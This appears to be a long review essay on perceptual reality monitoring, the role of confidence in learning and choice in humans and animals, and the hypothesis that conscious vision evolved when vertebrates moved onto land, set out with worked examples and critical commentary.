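Caution about answering cannot explain why images held still on the retina fade, or why a bright disc vanishes against a moving grid, because people see these things disappear. Michel thinks the monitor wrongly rejects both because they resemble signals it ought to reject, such as those from shadows or damage inside the eye. In blindsight the monitor's assumptions are supposed to be out of date, but here they are nearly always right, and the experimenters have created one of the rare situations in which they are wrong. The disc also shows that a strong signal can still be rejected.

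These effects support PRM less than a new prediction would, because researchers had described the fading of stabilised images by 1953. A 2015 review by Galina Rozhkova and Petr Nikolaev concluded that neurons' weaker response to unchanging input is not sufficient to explain the fading. It proposed an additional "interpretation mechanism", which Michel compares to the discriminator.

The remaining alternative is a filter early in vision, which would delete the signal, whereas a monitor would only stop it from becoming conscious. An early filter would be an unlikely explanation if the visual areas still represented the disc just as strongly after it vanished from awareness, and the disc still affected what people did.

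## What does confidence add to learning and choice, and does it require awareness?

A monitor that rates the brain's signals helps an animal only if the ratings change what it learns or does. Experimenters cannot observe such a monitor directly, so most of the evidence concerns confidence, an estimate of the probability that one's own answer or percept is correct. Confidence differs from a judgement that a signal is real. A driver can be sure that something is lying in the road but unsure whether it is a dog or a bag. But both are estimates of how much to trust one's own processing, and some theorists think awareness exists to supply or use such estimates.

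### Calibration and sensitivity

Confidence is well calibrated when it matches the proportion of answers that are correct. Suppose an observer answers ten questions, reports 70% confidence in each answer, and gets seven right. Her calibration is perfect, but her confidence doesn't indicate which three answers are wrong. Another observer also gets seven right, but reports 95% confidence in each right answer and 80% in each wrong one. His average confidence is 90.5%, so he is overconfident, yet he could find all his mistakes by rechecking the answers he rated at 80%. Metacognitive sensitivity is the degree to which confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. His is as high as it can be, while hers is zero.

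Comparing people on this measure is difficult because someone with better evidence will also find errors easier to spot. Researchers therefore calculate meta-d', the d' at which an ideal observer would produce the same pattern of confidence. In the earlier example, a person judges tilted stripes from evidence that averages −1 for left and 1 for right, so her d' is 2. If she feels sure whenever the evidence is more than 1 away from zero, she is sure of 59% of her right answers and 14% of her errors. Her confidence uses all her evidence, so her meta-d' is also 2. If she were sure of 59% of her right answers and 36% of her errors, her meta-d' would be only 1. The ratio of meta-d' to d', known as metacognitive efficiency, would be 0.5. A ratio above 1 means that confidence draws on information the choice did not use, as when someone notices a mistake just after pressing the button.

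### Learning when nobody marks the answers

People improve at difficult perceptual tasks even when nobody tells them whether they are right. Guggenmos, Wilbertz and colleagues (2016), in *Mesolimbic confidence signals guide perceptual learning in the absence of external feedback*, proposed that confidence stands in for the missing feedback. In their model, the observer compares confidence on each trial with a running average of past confidence, and the difference δ does the teaching:

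δ = confidence − expected confidence

expected confidence ← expected confidence + α × δ

connection ← connection + β × δ × (activity of the detector) × (activity of the chosen answer)

Here α and β are learning rates. Suppose expected confidence is 0.6, α is 0.5 and the observer's confidence is 0.8. Then δ is 0.2, expected confidence rises to 0.7, and the connections that led to the answer grow stronger. If confidence on the next trial is only 0.4, δ is −0.3, expected confidence falls to 0.55, and the connections that led to that answer weaken. Over many trials this strengthens the link from the left-tilt detector to the answer "left" and weakens misleading links, provided that confident answers are right more often than unsure ones. An observer who was confidently wrong about some kind of stimulus would instead strengthen the connections that produce the mistake.

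Guggenmos's team had 29 women in a scanner judge the tilt of faint stripes at the edge of vision, without feedback. Their contrast thresholds improved for stripes near the axis they had practised on but not near another axis, and part of the gain remained ten weeks later. Activity in the ventral striatum, an area that also responds to unexpected rewards, followed δ. Women with a stronger signal there tended to learn more, with a correlation of 0.40 on the left side and a weaker, non-significant one on the right. This fits the model but doesn't show that confidence caused the learning. Mere exposure to a stimulus may also improve performance, as *Distinct basal ganglia contributions to learning from implicit and explicit value signals* points out. Because the participants rated their confidence on every trial, it is also unclear whether the brain produces this signal when nobody asks for a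 rating.

If people can use confidence in place of feedback, those with better metacognition should learn more. For example, a radiologist may suspect that a certain chemical causes tumours but rarely find out whether her diagnoses were right. Hainguerlot, Vergnaud and de Gardelle (2018) tested this kind of learning in *Metacognitive ability predicts learning cue-stimulus associations in the absence of external feedback*. On each of 600 trials, 65 people saw a shape and then judged which of two circles contained more dots. After one shape, the left circle had more dots 75% of the time. After another, the right circle did equally often, and a third shape predicted nothing. The experimenters did not tell participants which shape was which, or whether their answers were right.

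Someone who is right 70% of the time will answer "left" on only 60% of trials after the left-favouring shape (0.75 × 0.7 + 0.25 × 0.3), close to the 50% after the uninformative one. Someone who knew which answers were errors could correct for them and recover the full 75%. As this reasoning predicts, metacognitive efficiency, measured in a separate session, averaged 0.97 for the 35 people who identified all three shapes and 0.76 for the other 30. The difference was only just significant (p = 0.04), but it remained after the researchers adjusted for memory and for accuracy at the dot task. Without such adjustments, metacognitive efficiency did not predict how well people performed overall.

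When feedback is available, confidence is useful in a different way, because it helps determine how much to learn from each outcome. In *Learning optimal decisions with confidence*, Drugowitsch, Mendonça and colleagues (2019) asked how an ideal learner should adjust the weights it gives to many noisy inputs after finding out whether a choice was right. It should change the weights little after a confident correct choice, which it expected to get right, and most after a confident error. After an unsure choice, it should change them moderately whatever the outcome. If the feedback is sometimes false, the learner should largely ignore a report that a very confident choice was wrong.

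In simulations of 1,000 choices, an approximation to this rule earned about as much reward as exact Bayesian learning. A simple rule that learned only from errors, at a fixed rate, did significantly worse and failed with 50 inputs. The analysis shows that a learner benefits from computing the probability that its choice is correct, which Drugowitsch's learner does from the accumulated evidence and the time the decision took. The analysis does not address whether that probability must be conscious.

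Animals' brains appear to do something similar. Lak, Okun and colleagues (2020), in *Dopaminergic and Prefrontal Basis of Learning from Sensory Confidence and Reward Value*, trained mice to choose between visual stimuli and found that their choices depended on past confidence as well as past rewards. In the model that fitted best, the reward a mouse expects is its confidence multiplied by the value it has learned for that option. If the learned value is 1, the error signal when the reward arrives is 0.1 for a mouse that was 90% sure and 0.4 for one that was 60% sure. The activity of dopamine neurons and medial prefrontal neurons tracked this expected reward before the outcome.

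### Looking again and stopping

Confidence can also affect a choice in progress. This is hard to test because people are usually more confident when they are more accurate, so either could explain what they do next. *Subjective Confidence Predicts Information Seeking in Decision Making*, a 2018 paper by Kobe Desender, Annika Boldt and Nick Yeung, separated the two. People judged whether the average colour of eight shapes was nearer to red or blue, which is hard when the average is close to the boundary and also when the individual colours vary widely. The experimenters matched accuracy across these two conditions, but people were less confident when the colours varied widely, and more likely to ask for further information. The first experiment had 20 people, and a second, preregistered experiment with 50 replicated the result.

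In a follow-up, *A Postdecisional Neural Marker of Confidence Predicts Information-Seeking in Decision-Making* (Desender, Murphy and colleagues, 2019), people gained five points for a correct answer, lost five for an error, and gave up one for a second, easier look. Looking again therefore improved their expected score only if it raised their chance of being right by more than ten percentage points. The researchers trained a program to tell high from low confidence in electrical recordings from the scalp. On separate trials, the program could predict from activity just after the initial decision whether a person would ask to look again. However, the two conditions differed slightly in accuracy and not significantly in confidence, so the follow-up did not repeat the separation of confidence from accuracy that made the 2018 experiment persuasive. Even in that experiment, people may simply have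 disliked mixed displays, which could have lowered their confidence and made them look again.

Misplaced confidence should have the opposite effect. In *Metacognition and diagnostic decision-making* (2026), people given a little information about a disease were 15 percentage points less likely than people given none, and 22 points less likely than people given a lot, to seek more.

People must also decide when to stop looking, and some theorists think this problem was important in the evolution of awareness. In *Confidence controls perceptual evidence accumulation*, Balsdon, Wyart and Mamassian (2020) showed 20 people a stream of tilted patches, four a second, and asked which of two overlapping categories the patches came from. In different blocks, people had to answer once they felt 70%, 85% or 90% likely to be right.

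| Target | Typical number of patches before answering | Actually correct |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 6.5 | 72% |
| 85% | 11.5 | 80% |
| 90% | 15 | 82% |

People waited longer for higher targets, but not long enough. Those who adjusted their stopping point more appropriately also had higher metacognitive efficiency in a separate session, where the experimenters controlled how many patches people saw. In that session, seeing more patches than they had earlier chosen to see did not make people more accurate. The model that explained this best was one in which people stopped gathering evidence for their choice before the patches ended, although their confidence seemed to go on using the later patches. Balsdon and colleagues think that confidence sets the stopping point as evidence arrives, but they leave the test of causation to later work. Because the instructions told people to stop at a certain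 level of confidence, the experiment also doesn't show that people use confidence this way without being told to.

### Confidence in rats and monkeys

Kepecs, Uchida and colleagues (2008), in *Neural correlates, computation and behavioural impact of decision confidence*, trained rats to sort mixtures of two odours by which odour was stronger, a task that is harder when the mixture is close to even. Reward came after a delay, so a rat that expected to be wrong did better to give up and start another trial. The rats waited longer when a simple model predicted higher confidence.

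In that model, confidence is the distance between the perceived smell and the category boundary. Suppose the boundary is at 0, noise has a standard deviation of 1, and the evidence averages 1 for an easy mixture and 0.25 for a hard one. The average distance from the boundary is then:

| Mixture | Correct choices | Errors |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 1.29 | 0.53 |
| Hard | 0.90 | 0.71 |

In the model, easier mixtures produce higher confidence after correct choices but lower confidence after errors, because noise that pushes an easy mixture over the boundary usually pushes it only just over. A rat that had only learned which mixtures tend to bring rewards would be equally confident after right and wrong choices about the same mixture. The activity of many neurons in the rats' orbitofrontal cortex, low in the front of the brain, matched the model and could not readily be explained by learned associations.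 When researchers later inactivated this area, how long rats waited for a reward no longer properly reflected their confidence, though the rats sorted the odours as accurately as before.

In a 2001 experiment, Robert Hampton showed each of two rhesus monkeys a picture and, after a delay, tested whether it could pick out that picture. On most trials the monkey could decline the test and receive a less attractive food. On the rest it had to take the test. The monkeys were more accurate on tests they had chosen than on tests they had to take, and they declined more often when Hampton showed no picture before the delay. He concluded that the monkeys knew whether they remembered.

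Peter Carruthers and other critics reply that none of this requires a representation of one's own mind. A rat can represent a smell as being close to the boundary, and a monkey can decline a test because no picture comes strongly to mind. The animal's uncertainty would then be a property of its first-order state, such as a weak tendency to choose one option, and another mechanism could make the animal wait less or decline when that tendency is weak. Recordings from monkeys give this reply some support. *Metacognition in human decision-making* describes an experiment in which monkeys judged which way dots were moving and could sometimes take a smaller, certain reward instead. The experimenters reported signs of confidence in the same parietal neurons whose firing builds up as evidence for a choice accumulates, which suggests that confidence does not need a separate monitoring process.

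According to *Metacognition in nonhuman primates*, a review of these methods, no existing task excludes every non-metacognitive explanation. Simple associative learning still doesn't explain all the results well, because some animals transferred the "decline" response to new tasks and others kept using it when feedback came only after a batch of trials. This evidence doesn't answer Carruthers's reply, which doesn't depend on associative learning. The animal studies show that brains compute confidence and act on it, but they leave open whether the animal represents itself as being unsure, as higher-order theories would require.

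### Confidence without awareness

Researchers can ask people about awareness as well as confidence. In a review separate from his chapter on PRM, Michel defends confidence measures as a way to test for awareness, since people seem able to judge explicitly only the percepts they are conscious of. PRM, as Michel presents it, gives a reason to expect this, because a person who answers correctly from a signal without a pointer should feel that they are guessing.

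Alexandra Vlassova, Chris Donkin and Joel Pearson (2014) provide some of the best evidence for this view. People judged the direction of moving dots, some of which the researchers made invisible by showing a stronger image to the other eye. The invisible dots made people more accurate but not more confident. Navindra Persaud, Peter McLeod and Alan Cowey (2007) measured confidence with bets instead of ratings. After each choice, participants bet a small or large amount of money on being right, and the blindsight patient GY often bet low even when his answers about his blind field were correct.

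Betting is an indirect measure of awareness, because a low bet may reflect dislike of losing more than lack of awareness. Someone who is right 70% of the time gains an average of 40p by betting £1 and 20p by betting 50p, so they should always bet high, even if they see nothing.

Other results suggest that confidence can be informative without reported awareness. Lucie Charles and colleagues (2013) briefly showed people a digit and then masked it. Even when people reported seeing nothing, they could judge better than chance whether their answer about the digit had been wrong. A brain response that normally follows an error appeared only when they had seen the digit, so the researchers proposed two mechanisms, one conscious and one that works unconsciously from statistical cues. In experiments on judging tilt by Boris Jachs and colleagues (2015), awareness greatly affected accuracy but had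 a much smaller effect on metacognitive sensitivity.

These findings have two weak points. People who report seeing nothing may have seen something but be cautious about saying so. They may also judge their answers from conscious cues other than the stimulus, such as how long they hesitated. In that case, they could still have useful confidence about a percept they didn't experience, but their metacognition would be about their own behaviour.

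The evidence from learning is harder to dismiss. Aurelio Cortese, Lau and Mitsuo Kawato (2020) scanned people who had to choose between two actions. A computer decoded a pattern of each person's brain activity in real time, and that pattern determined which action was likely to bring a reward. The design kept people unaware of the pattern, but they still learned to choose well within about 200 trials, and their learning was correlated with how well their confidence tracked their success. They also got feedback from rewards, so they were not learning from confidence alone. *The value of confidence* describes related work in which a sense of accomplishment at one task helped people learn about stimuli they had not been aware of.

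Participants in the hidden-pattern experiment were presumably consciously sure or unsure, but they were unaware of what made them feel that way. The experiment is therefore evidence against the claim that confidence must be about something the person consciously perceives, but not against the weaker claim that feeling confident is itself a conscious state. Overall, the evidence suggests that awareness of a stimulus makes confidence more accurate, but that confidence does not always require awareness of the stimulus.

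Confidence and awareness could also go together because one mechanism produces both. *Evidence accumulation relates to perceptual consciousness and monitoring* (2021) models detection as a process in which evidence builds up over time and the person perceives the stimulus if the total ever reaches a bound. The same accumulation accounts for confidence. If this is right, the two should usually rise and fall together even if neither has the function of producing the other.

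### Learning to be conscious

Axel Cleeremans thinks that the brain learns to be conscious by continually and unconsciously redescribing its own activity to itself. For instance, a first-order system learns to identify odours, and a second system learns what the first system's states are like and when they tend to be right. This produces higher-order representations that the brain did not have at birth. Cleeremans and his colleagues have built artificial versions in which one network learns to bet on another's answers. He also thinks that experience requires an agent that cares about its states, so a system that only sorted its answers into good and bad bets would not have experiences.

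Peters and Azimi Asrari describe a more specific version of what a brain might learn. They propose that it combines a current estimate of how noisy a first-order representation is with expectations about how noisy such representations usually are, by Bayes' rule:

P(noise | estimate) ∝ P(estimate | noise) × P(noise)

The last term must come from experience. In 2022, Winter and Peters compared central with peripheral vision and showed that simple errors in these expectations could explain why people's judgements of their own uncertainty sometimes don't match their accuracy.

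This gives Cleeremans's proposal a measurable component, but estimating noise is very different from having an experience. He holds that the redescription happens unconsciously, so he still has to explain why its products are conscious when much else that brains learn is not. His theory also implies that newborns have little or no conscious experience of what their brains have not yet redescribed. A defender can say that the learning begins before birth and that its earliest forms are simple. The theory would be easier to test if people became aware of stimuli by learning to judge their own accuracy in a new task, such as discriminating stimuli in a blind field. Evidence that people learn faster when their confidence is accurate does not bear on this, because participants in those experiments already had that confidence.

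## When, and in which animals, could reality monitoring have evolved?

Rats and monkeys act on their own confidence, but this doesn't reveal when animals first needed to tell what they were perceiving from what they were only simulating. Fleming and Michel propose an answer for vision. Their article appeared in *Behavioral and Brain Sciences* with 34 commentaries in June 2026, and it traces conscious vision to the move of vertebrates from water to land, some 380 to 400 million years ago. The argument has four premises:

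1. Conscious vision is slow. Events up to about 400 milliseconds after a stimulus can still change how people see it.
2. A process this slow cannot guide fast reactions, so unconscious vision must guide them.
3. Slow vision can support model-based planning, in which an animal chooses an action by simulating its outcome in an internal model of the world. Planning pays only if the animal sees things from far enough away to have time for it.
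4. Vertebrates can see about a hundred times further on land than in water.

An animal's sensory horizon, as Fleming and Michel define it, is the distance at which it can detect something new without moving. If their premises hold, most aquatic animals have horizons too short for conscious vision to be useful, and Fleming and Michel infer that these animals probably lack it. According to *From water to land*, a review of how vertebrate eyes evolved, vertebrates had been seeing underwater for more than 150 million years before they moved onto land. On Fleming and Michel's hypothesis, they saw without visual experience during that time.

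### How late an experience can change

The evidence that conscious perception is slow comes from postdictive effects, in which a later event changes how people perceive an earlier one. In masking, for example, people may not see a target at all if a second shape appears around it 70 milliseconds later. Fleming and Michel reason that the second shape could not have hidden the target if it had already become conscious, so conscious perception must take at least 70 milliseconds. It could take longer, since some other event might erase the target even later.

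Other experiments give a much higher bound. The longest delay comes from Vernier stimuli, pairs of vertical bars in which the lower bar sits slightly to the left or right of the upper one. If a pair with a left offset quickly follows a pair with a right offset, people see one pair with no offset. In 2019 Leila Drissi-Daoudi, Adrien Doerig and Michael Herzog showed people a moving stream of bar pairs. Only the first pair had an offset, but people saw the offset along the whole stream and named its direction correctly 75% of the time. When a pair up to 450 milliseconds later had the opposite offset, the two cancelled and accuracy fell to chance. This happened even when people knew the design and tried to focus on the first pair.

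The time since the stream began also mattered. Offsets at 100 and 550 milliseconds did not cancel, although they were only 450 milliseconds apart. The visual system seems to collect information for a fixed window of about 450 milliseconds and then start again.

Attention can also affect how well people see something that is already gone. Claire Sergent and colleagues used a cue to draw people's attention to the place where a pattern had been, up to 400 milliseconds after it vanished. People then identified the pattern better and reported seeing it more clearly. In a later experiment with striped patterns, the cue made people guess less often but did not make their answers more precise. Fleming and Michel conclude that the cue determined whether people saw the pattern at all, rather than just sharpening an experience they already had.

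This much delay seems hard to reconcile with sport. A fast baseball pitch reaches the batter in about 375 milliseconds. If conscious vision takes 350 milliseconds, the batter has to swing while consciously seeing the ball leave the pitcher's hand, yet batters feel that they hit the ball as it arrives. Fleming and Michel reply that an experience can represent two events as simultaneous without occurring when they do. The batter could experience both the swing and the ball's arrival late, and would have no way of noticing the delay.

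### Acting before seeing

People can move their eyes towards whichever of two pictures contains an animal in less than 150 milliseconds, and towards a face in about 100. If conscious vision takes 350 milliseconds, unconscious vision must guide these movements. Fleming and Michel also cite a patient known as DF, whose brain damage impaired her conscious perception of shape but left her able to guide her actions. Healthy people show a milder split between perception and action. The inside of a hollow mask looks like a normal face that sticks out, but people who flick at targets on its surface aim at where the targets really are.

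Flexible control seems to depend more on awareness. In one kind of experiment, people are shown a word such as "referee" and asked to complete "ref..." with any other word. They do this easily when they consciously see the word. When it appears too briefly for them to see, they use it more often than they would by chance, despite trying to avoid it.

Persaud and Cowey (2008) gave the blindsight patient GY a similar task. A striped pattern appeared in the upper or lower part of his visual field, and he had to name the opposite position. He did this easily on his sighted side, but on his blind side he tended to name the real position, and did so more often as the pattern's contrast increased. Phillips thinks GY has poor conscious vision on that side, which could explain why GY found the task hard. The effect of contrast is harder for Phillips to explain, because a clearer experience should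 have made the instruction easier to follow.

However, naming the opposite position only requires following a rule, not simulating what would happen next. GY's errors therefore support the claim that flexible responses need awareness more strongly than the narrower claim that planning needs it.

### Seeing far enough to plan

Water scatters and absorbs light. Physicists measure this with the attenuation length, L, the distance over which a parallel beam loses 63% of its light. The proportion left after a distance x is e^(−x/L). For bluish light, the attenuation length is up to 24 metres in clear ocean water and 2 to 7 metres in coastal or fresh water. The figure for air is more than 25,000 metres, which Fleming and Michel take from MacIver and Finlay's *The neuroecology of the water-to-land transition*.

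| Medium | Attenuation length | Light left after 10 m | Light left after 100 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coastal water | 5 m | 14% | Almost none |
| Clear ocean | 24 m | 66% | 1.6% |
| Air | 25,000 m | Over 99.9% | 99.6% |

How far an animal sees also depends on its eyes. In Quanta Magazine's *Why did life move to land* (2017), the neuroscientist Malcolm MacIver compares growing bigger eyes underwater to switching on high beams in fog. In air, a bigger eye lets an animal see proportionately further. Taking such factors into account, MacIver and his colleagues estimate that visual range increased about a hundredfold, which would enlarge the volume an animal can see about a millionfold (100³). *A short natural history of mental time travels* notes that an animal needs a neck to scan so much space, and that fish instead have a special brain pathway for very fast escapes.

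Seeing farther gives an animal time to plan, but planning must also work better than the alternatives. Mugan and MacIver (2020), in *Spatial planning with long visual range benefits escape from visual predators*, simulated prey that had to cross a grid to safety while a predator hunted it. When the prey planned, it imagined up to 5,000 future states before each move, enough to look about six moves ahead. When it relied on habit, it chose a whole route that had worked before and followed it whatever the predator did.

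In open settings, which stood for midwater, prey that saw further survived more often and gained more from simulating more states. But habit did about as well as the most extensive planning however far the prey could see, because the successful routes were nearly all the same and kept to the edges. Planning clearly beat habit only with a medium amount of clutter, which gave prey places to hide and several possible routes. When Mugan and MacIver shortened the prey's sight in these settings, planning did no better than habit had done with long sight. Animals therefore seem to benefit from planning where they can see far but the view is patchy, as in a savanna.

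Mugan and MacIver then matched their grids to natural habitats by the pattern of gaps in the cover. Planning had a significant advantage over habit in the land-like settings, but not in those resembling coastal water or in those resembling salt marshes and coral reefs. This is at odds with Fleming and Michel's suggestion that clutter might favour planning in coral reefs, unlike elsewhere underwater. The simulations don't rule out such an advantage, since only 42 of the settings resembled reefs and marshes, and a difference too small to be significant there could still matter to real fish.

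The simulations may also exaggerate the value of planning. The prey knew the whole layout and had an accurate model of how the predator chose its moves. Mugan and MacIver compared planning with an unusually rigid habit, following a memorised route, but even an animal that never plans can turn away from a predator it sees. They did not simulate prey that reacted this way, so their results show that planning beats a memorised route, but not how much it beats good reflexes.

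### Keeping plans apart from percepts

An animal that plans with its perceptual system must not mistake its simulations for the present world, or it might flee from a dog it has only imagined jumping over a fence. Fleming and Michel propose that the monitor in PRM prevents this mistake. The signals it accepts form a stable picture from which the animal can plan.

If this is right, most simulations should be unconscious, and their speed makes that plausible. When a rat pauses at a junction in a maze, activity in its hippocampus, which is important for memory and navigation, represents places farther along the possible paths. In one experiment, this activity alternated between two upcoming paths eight times a second, giving each about 125 milliseconds. Whole simulated sequences usually take less than 200 milliseconds. Fleming and Michel argue that if people experienced such bursts, the bursts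 would constantly compete with what they see. Conscious mental images are an exception, for which Fleming and Michel give the usual reply that other knowledge overrides the monitor.

But people also plan consciously, for example when they picture how to arrange furniture. A commentator who otherwise likes the account points out that it doesn't explain this. If fast, unconscious simulation does most of the planning, it is unclear what conscious planning adds, if anything.

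Seeing farther also creates the problem of when to stop looking, a version of the general difficulty of knowing when to stop thinking, which the philosopher Jerry Fodor named after Hamlet. A fish that sees a predator a body length away has no choice about how long to look, but an animal that sees one across a plain can keep gathering evidence until it is too late to escape. Fleming and Michel suggest that the reality monitor came to solve this problem too. On their account, it estimates how reliable the animal's current perception is. When the estimate is high enough, it ends the gathering of evidence, and the animal plans from what it has.

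Suppose one glance gives an animal a d' of 1 for detecting a predator, and each further glance is independent. After n glances d' is √n, so if a predator is present half the time, the animal is right 69% of the time after one glance, 84% after four and 93% after nine. In haze, where one glance gives a d' of only 0.5, it takes 16 glances to reach 84%. A monitor that stops gathering evidence at a fixed level of confidence should therefore wait four times as long in haze.

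This explains why Fleming and Michel predict longer windows when signals are less reliable. But each glance also adds to the risk of being caught. If it adds two percentage points, and a correct judgement otherwise saves the animal, six glances are best in clear air and five in haze. A monitor that took account of this risk would not wait longer for poor signals, so evidence against the prediction would be evidence against a fixed confidence threshold, but not necessarily against a monitor.

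Evidence that monitoring controls when people stop searching comes mostly from the experiments in which confidence guided their search for more information. Fleming and Michel also cite an experiment on monkeys with damage to the visual cortex. The monkeys moved their eyes directly to a hidden target in the blind field but then kept searching, perhaps because they had no signal that they had found it. Fleming and Michel call this interpretation speculative.

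The hypothesis makes other predictions that experiments could test:

- Fish should not be susceptible to long postdictive effects, because the window should be shorter in animals with shorter sensory horizons.
- Bursts of simulation in the brain should begin only once a person is confident enough about what is there.
- Only animals with large sensory horizons that can simulate events internally should have reality monitoring.
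- If researchers restrict one sense, for example with artificial fog, people may come to rely more on another for planning.

The prediction about fish may be testable, because a Vernier experiment only requires an animal to choose between left and right. A short window in fish would show only how long their visual systems combine information, not that they lack visual experience.

### Slow, or fast and revisable?

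Phillips argues in his commentary that postdiction does not show that conscious vision is slow. He suggests that people may become conscious of a stimulus quickly, in a partial and unsettled way, and then revise the experience as more information arrives. Different features may also reach consciousness at different times, since people detect that something has moved before they can identify its details. In that case the target does not become conscious at a single moment, so there is no single delay to measure.

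In the Vernier experiment, Phillips's view allows that people are briefly conscious of the first offset before the later one removes it. Fleming and Michel had anticipated this reply and called it ad hoc. Theorists who believe in experiences that people can't report usually invoke them when attention is elsewhere, but these participants were attending to the stimulus and still couldn't identify it. If a brief, unreportable experience can explain the Vernier results, it could also explain ordinary masking, where most researchers accept that people don't see the target.

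Phillips replies that people may be able to use the early experience if they are quick. Joel Lachter and Frank Durgin found that people could tell a masked target from a display with no target much better when they had to answer fast than when they answered slowly. Some information about the target was evidently available briefly and then lost. Fleming and Michel could say that unconscious perception drove the fast answers, but Phillips points out that whether fast responses are unconscious is part of the dispute. He also considers much of the supporting evidence unsettled, including the studies of patient DF and of actions that seem to escape visual illusions. Sergent's cues may have strengthened a fading memory of the pattern instead of making an unconscious pattern conscious.

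A 1995 experiment by Nelson Cowan and Emily Greenspahn seemed to offer a way to decide. They showed people a target on the left and, 100 milliseconds later, another on the right, which looks like one object moving across. On half of the trials the second target appeared on the left again, so nobody could anticipate the movement. People pressed a button either when the object seemed to pass the midpoint or when it reached the end.

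The brain cannot know that the object "passed the midpoint" until the second target has appeared. Fleming and Michel therefore argue that if people were conscious of the second target at once and added the movement afterwards, they should respond faster to the endpoint than to the midpoint. Response times were the same, which suggests that the whole movement became conscious together. But Phillips thinks that a general impression of motion could arrive as early as the second target and trigger the midpoint response. In *On the speed of conscious perception*, Turner, Hogendoorn and Gwilliams also argue that in models where the brain keeps a continually updated record of recent events, one update adds both the endpoint and the path to it, so people should respond equally quickly to either.

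Turner and colleagues conclude that current evidence cannot separate the fast and slow accounts. Daniel Dennett and Marcel Kinsbourne argued similarly in 1992 that two systems could process a stimulus and behave in the same way, and differ only in which stage of the processing is conscious. Postdiction is evidence of how long the visual system combines information, but not of when the result becomes conscious. In *Postdiction*, Shimojo (2014) distinguishes four kinds of mechanism, including the revision of memory, and an experience that has been revised in memory may have come early.

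Recordings from the brain might make one account more plausible. In a study of speech, Laura Gwilliams and colleagues found that the brain waits about 450 milliseconds before committing to whether a sound was, say, a "b" or a "p", so that later parts of the word can help decide. This resembles the slow account, though we still have to assume that commitment and awareness occur together. Turner and colleagues also suggest testing whether people can distinguish a stimulus whose offset has cancelled from one that never had an offset. If their confidence differs, the two were not identical for them.

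The land hypothesis does not depend entirely on conscious vision being slow. In *Conscious vision*, de Jong accepts that moving to land changed the timing of conscious vision, but does not accept that postdiction implies a slow and discrete process. If conscious vision is fast and revisable, seeing farther could still have favoured combining information for longer and using the result to plan. But conscious vision could then also help with quick reactions, so a short sensory horizon would no longer be a reason to deny that fish have it.

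### Fish, spiders and smell

Even if conscious vision takes 450 milliseconds, fish may have enough time to use it. Allen, in *Fish see further than you might think*, argues that the things that matter to fish lie outside this window, so reality monitoring probably evolved well before the transition to land. The simulation paper gives this some support, since it estimates that an aquatic animal's decisions have a timescale on the order of a second. A predator that a fish sees at 3 metres, approaching at 2 metres a second, takes 1.5 seconds to arrive, which would leave about a second after the experience. If the fish first sees it at half a metre, it arrives in a quarter of a second. Whether a fish has enough time therefore depends largely on the water and the size of the predator, and Fleming and Michel's figure of one or two body lengths cannot apply to every fish.

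Fish also do more than escape predators. Browning and Veit, in *Evolution, time, and the observer*, agree that conscious vision is too slow for fleeing an ambush, but point out that animals move between feeding grounds, look for shelter and interact with their own kind. None of these requires an instant response. Many sharks stalk their prey, and cleaner fish inspect other fish for parasites. Slow vision may therefore be useful to an animal even if it could never help the animal escape a predator.

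Fish also have senses that reach further than their eyes. They hear, many detect vibrations through a row of sensors along the body called the lateral line, and some sense chemicals or electric fields. Browning and Veit argue that if a long horizon favours reality monitoring, these senses could have favoured it underwater. Tony Cheng and Philip Tseng add that sound travels far in water, and that goldfish startle more strongly when they see and hear something at once. They think the analysis should have begun with all of an animal's senses together.

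Fleming and Michel restricted their account to vision and left open what it implies for other senses. They suggest that an animal that never plans with vision might feel pain consciously but see unconsciously, much as people with blindsight do on one side of their visual field. They also list possible exceptions among aquatic animals, such as octopuses, dolphins and whales that echolocate over long distances, and gobies that learn the layout of tide pools. Groupers cooperate with moray eels to catch prey hidden in reefs, and archerfish shoot water at insects above the surface. In their response to the commentaries, Fleming and Michel discuss the limits of their conclusions for other senses and for aquatic animals, but maintain that sensory horizons strongly constrain theories of visual consciousness and yield new hypotheses to test.

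With so many exceptions, the transition to land matters less than the combination of long visual range, patchy surroundings and a need to plan, which may have arisen more than once. Jablonka and Englander, in *Conscious vision in fish*, reject the proposed boundary altogether. They think most fish probably have conscious vision, based on what fish can learn and how they evolved.

Jumping spiders pose a different problem. They hunt by sight at a distance, and experiments indicate that they use what they saw from one place to guide what they do in another. By Fleming and Michel's reasoning, these tiny animals should need reality monitoring and should be conscious. One commentary raises the questions of whether this follows and whether anyone could know what sort of consciousness the spiders had. A defender of their view could accept that spiders are conscious, or argue that they follow simpler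 rules without simulating anything. The second answer would need evidence about how spiders choose their routes, since their behaviour looks like planning.

Living on land and seeing well are also not enough for planning. Mugan and MacIver note that many reptiles do both, yet there is less evidence of planning in reptiles than in mammals and birds. Planning takes much more computation the further ahead an animal looks, and small or cold brains may not manage it in time. Suddendorf and Redshaw, in *Peeking ahead in space and time*, observe that planning and reality monitoring develop relatively late in children and are not universal among land animals. If conscious vision required these abilities as psychologists test them, young children might lack it. Fleming and Michel mean a simpler ability that is faster and more automatic, but they then need evidence of it in each animal, which tests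 of deliberate planning won't provide.

Mugan and MacIver think that early mammals may have begun to plan using smell, for example to work out a route around a predator's den, and later used planning for moving threats that they could see. If so, long-range vision extended an ability that mammals already had. In people, smell often works without awareness. Coppin, in *The case of conscious olfaction*, suggests that conscious smell may be more an add-on than a necessity, which fits the idea that awareness depends on what a sense is used for.

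In *Consciousness science as a marketplace of rationalizations*, Mazor raises the more general worry that theories about the experience of other beings are often untestable, and that people may favour the ones that justify what they already do. A theory on which most fish have no visual experience is open to that suspicion, because people catch and farm fish in enormous numbers. This is a reason to ask for a test that could count against the theory, though it is not evidence that the theory is false.

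### Rats that react to a meal that isn't there

Experiments on rats offer a more direct way to study reality monitoring in animals, because they test whether a rat treats something it only expects as if it were present. In 1981 Peter Holland taught rats that a tone signalled food. He then played the tone without the food and made the rats ill. Later they ate less of the food, although they had never been ill after eating it. The tone had apparently called up a representation of the food, and the rats had learned as if the food had been there.

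Longer training weakens this mistake. After many pairings of tone and food, rats still expect food when they hear the tone, but illness following the tone no longer puts them off the food. Michael McDannald, Geoffrey Schoenbaum and colleagues used this effect of training to study schizophrenia. In 2011 they reported that rats with part of the hippocampus damaged soon after birth, a common animal model of schizophrenia, avoided a sweet drink after its signal had been followed by illness, while undamaged rats with the same training did not. The researchers describe this as impaired reality testing.

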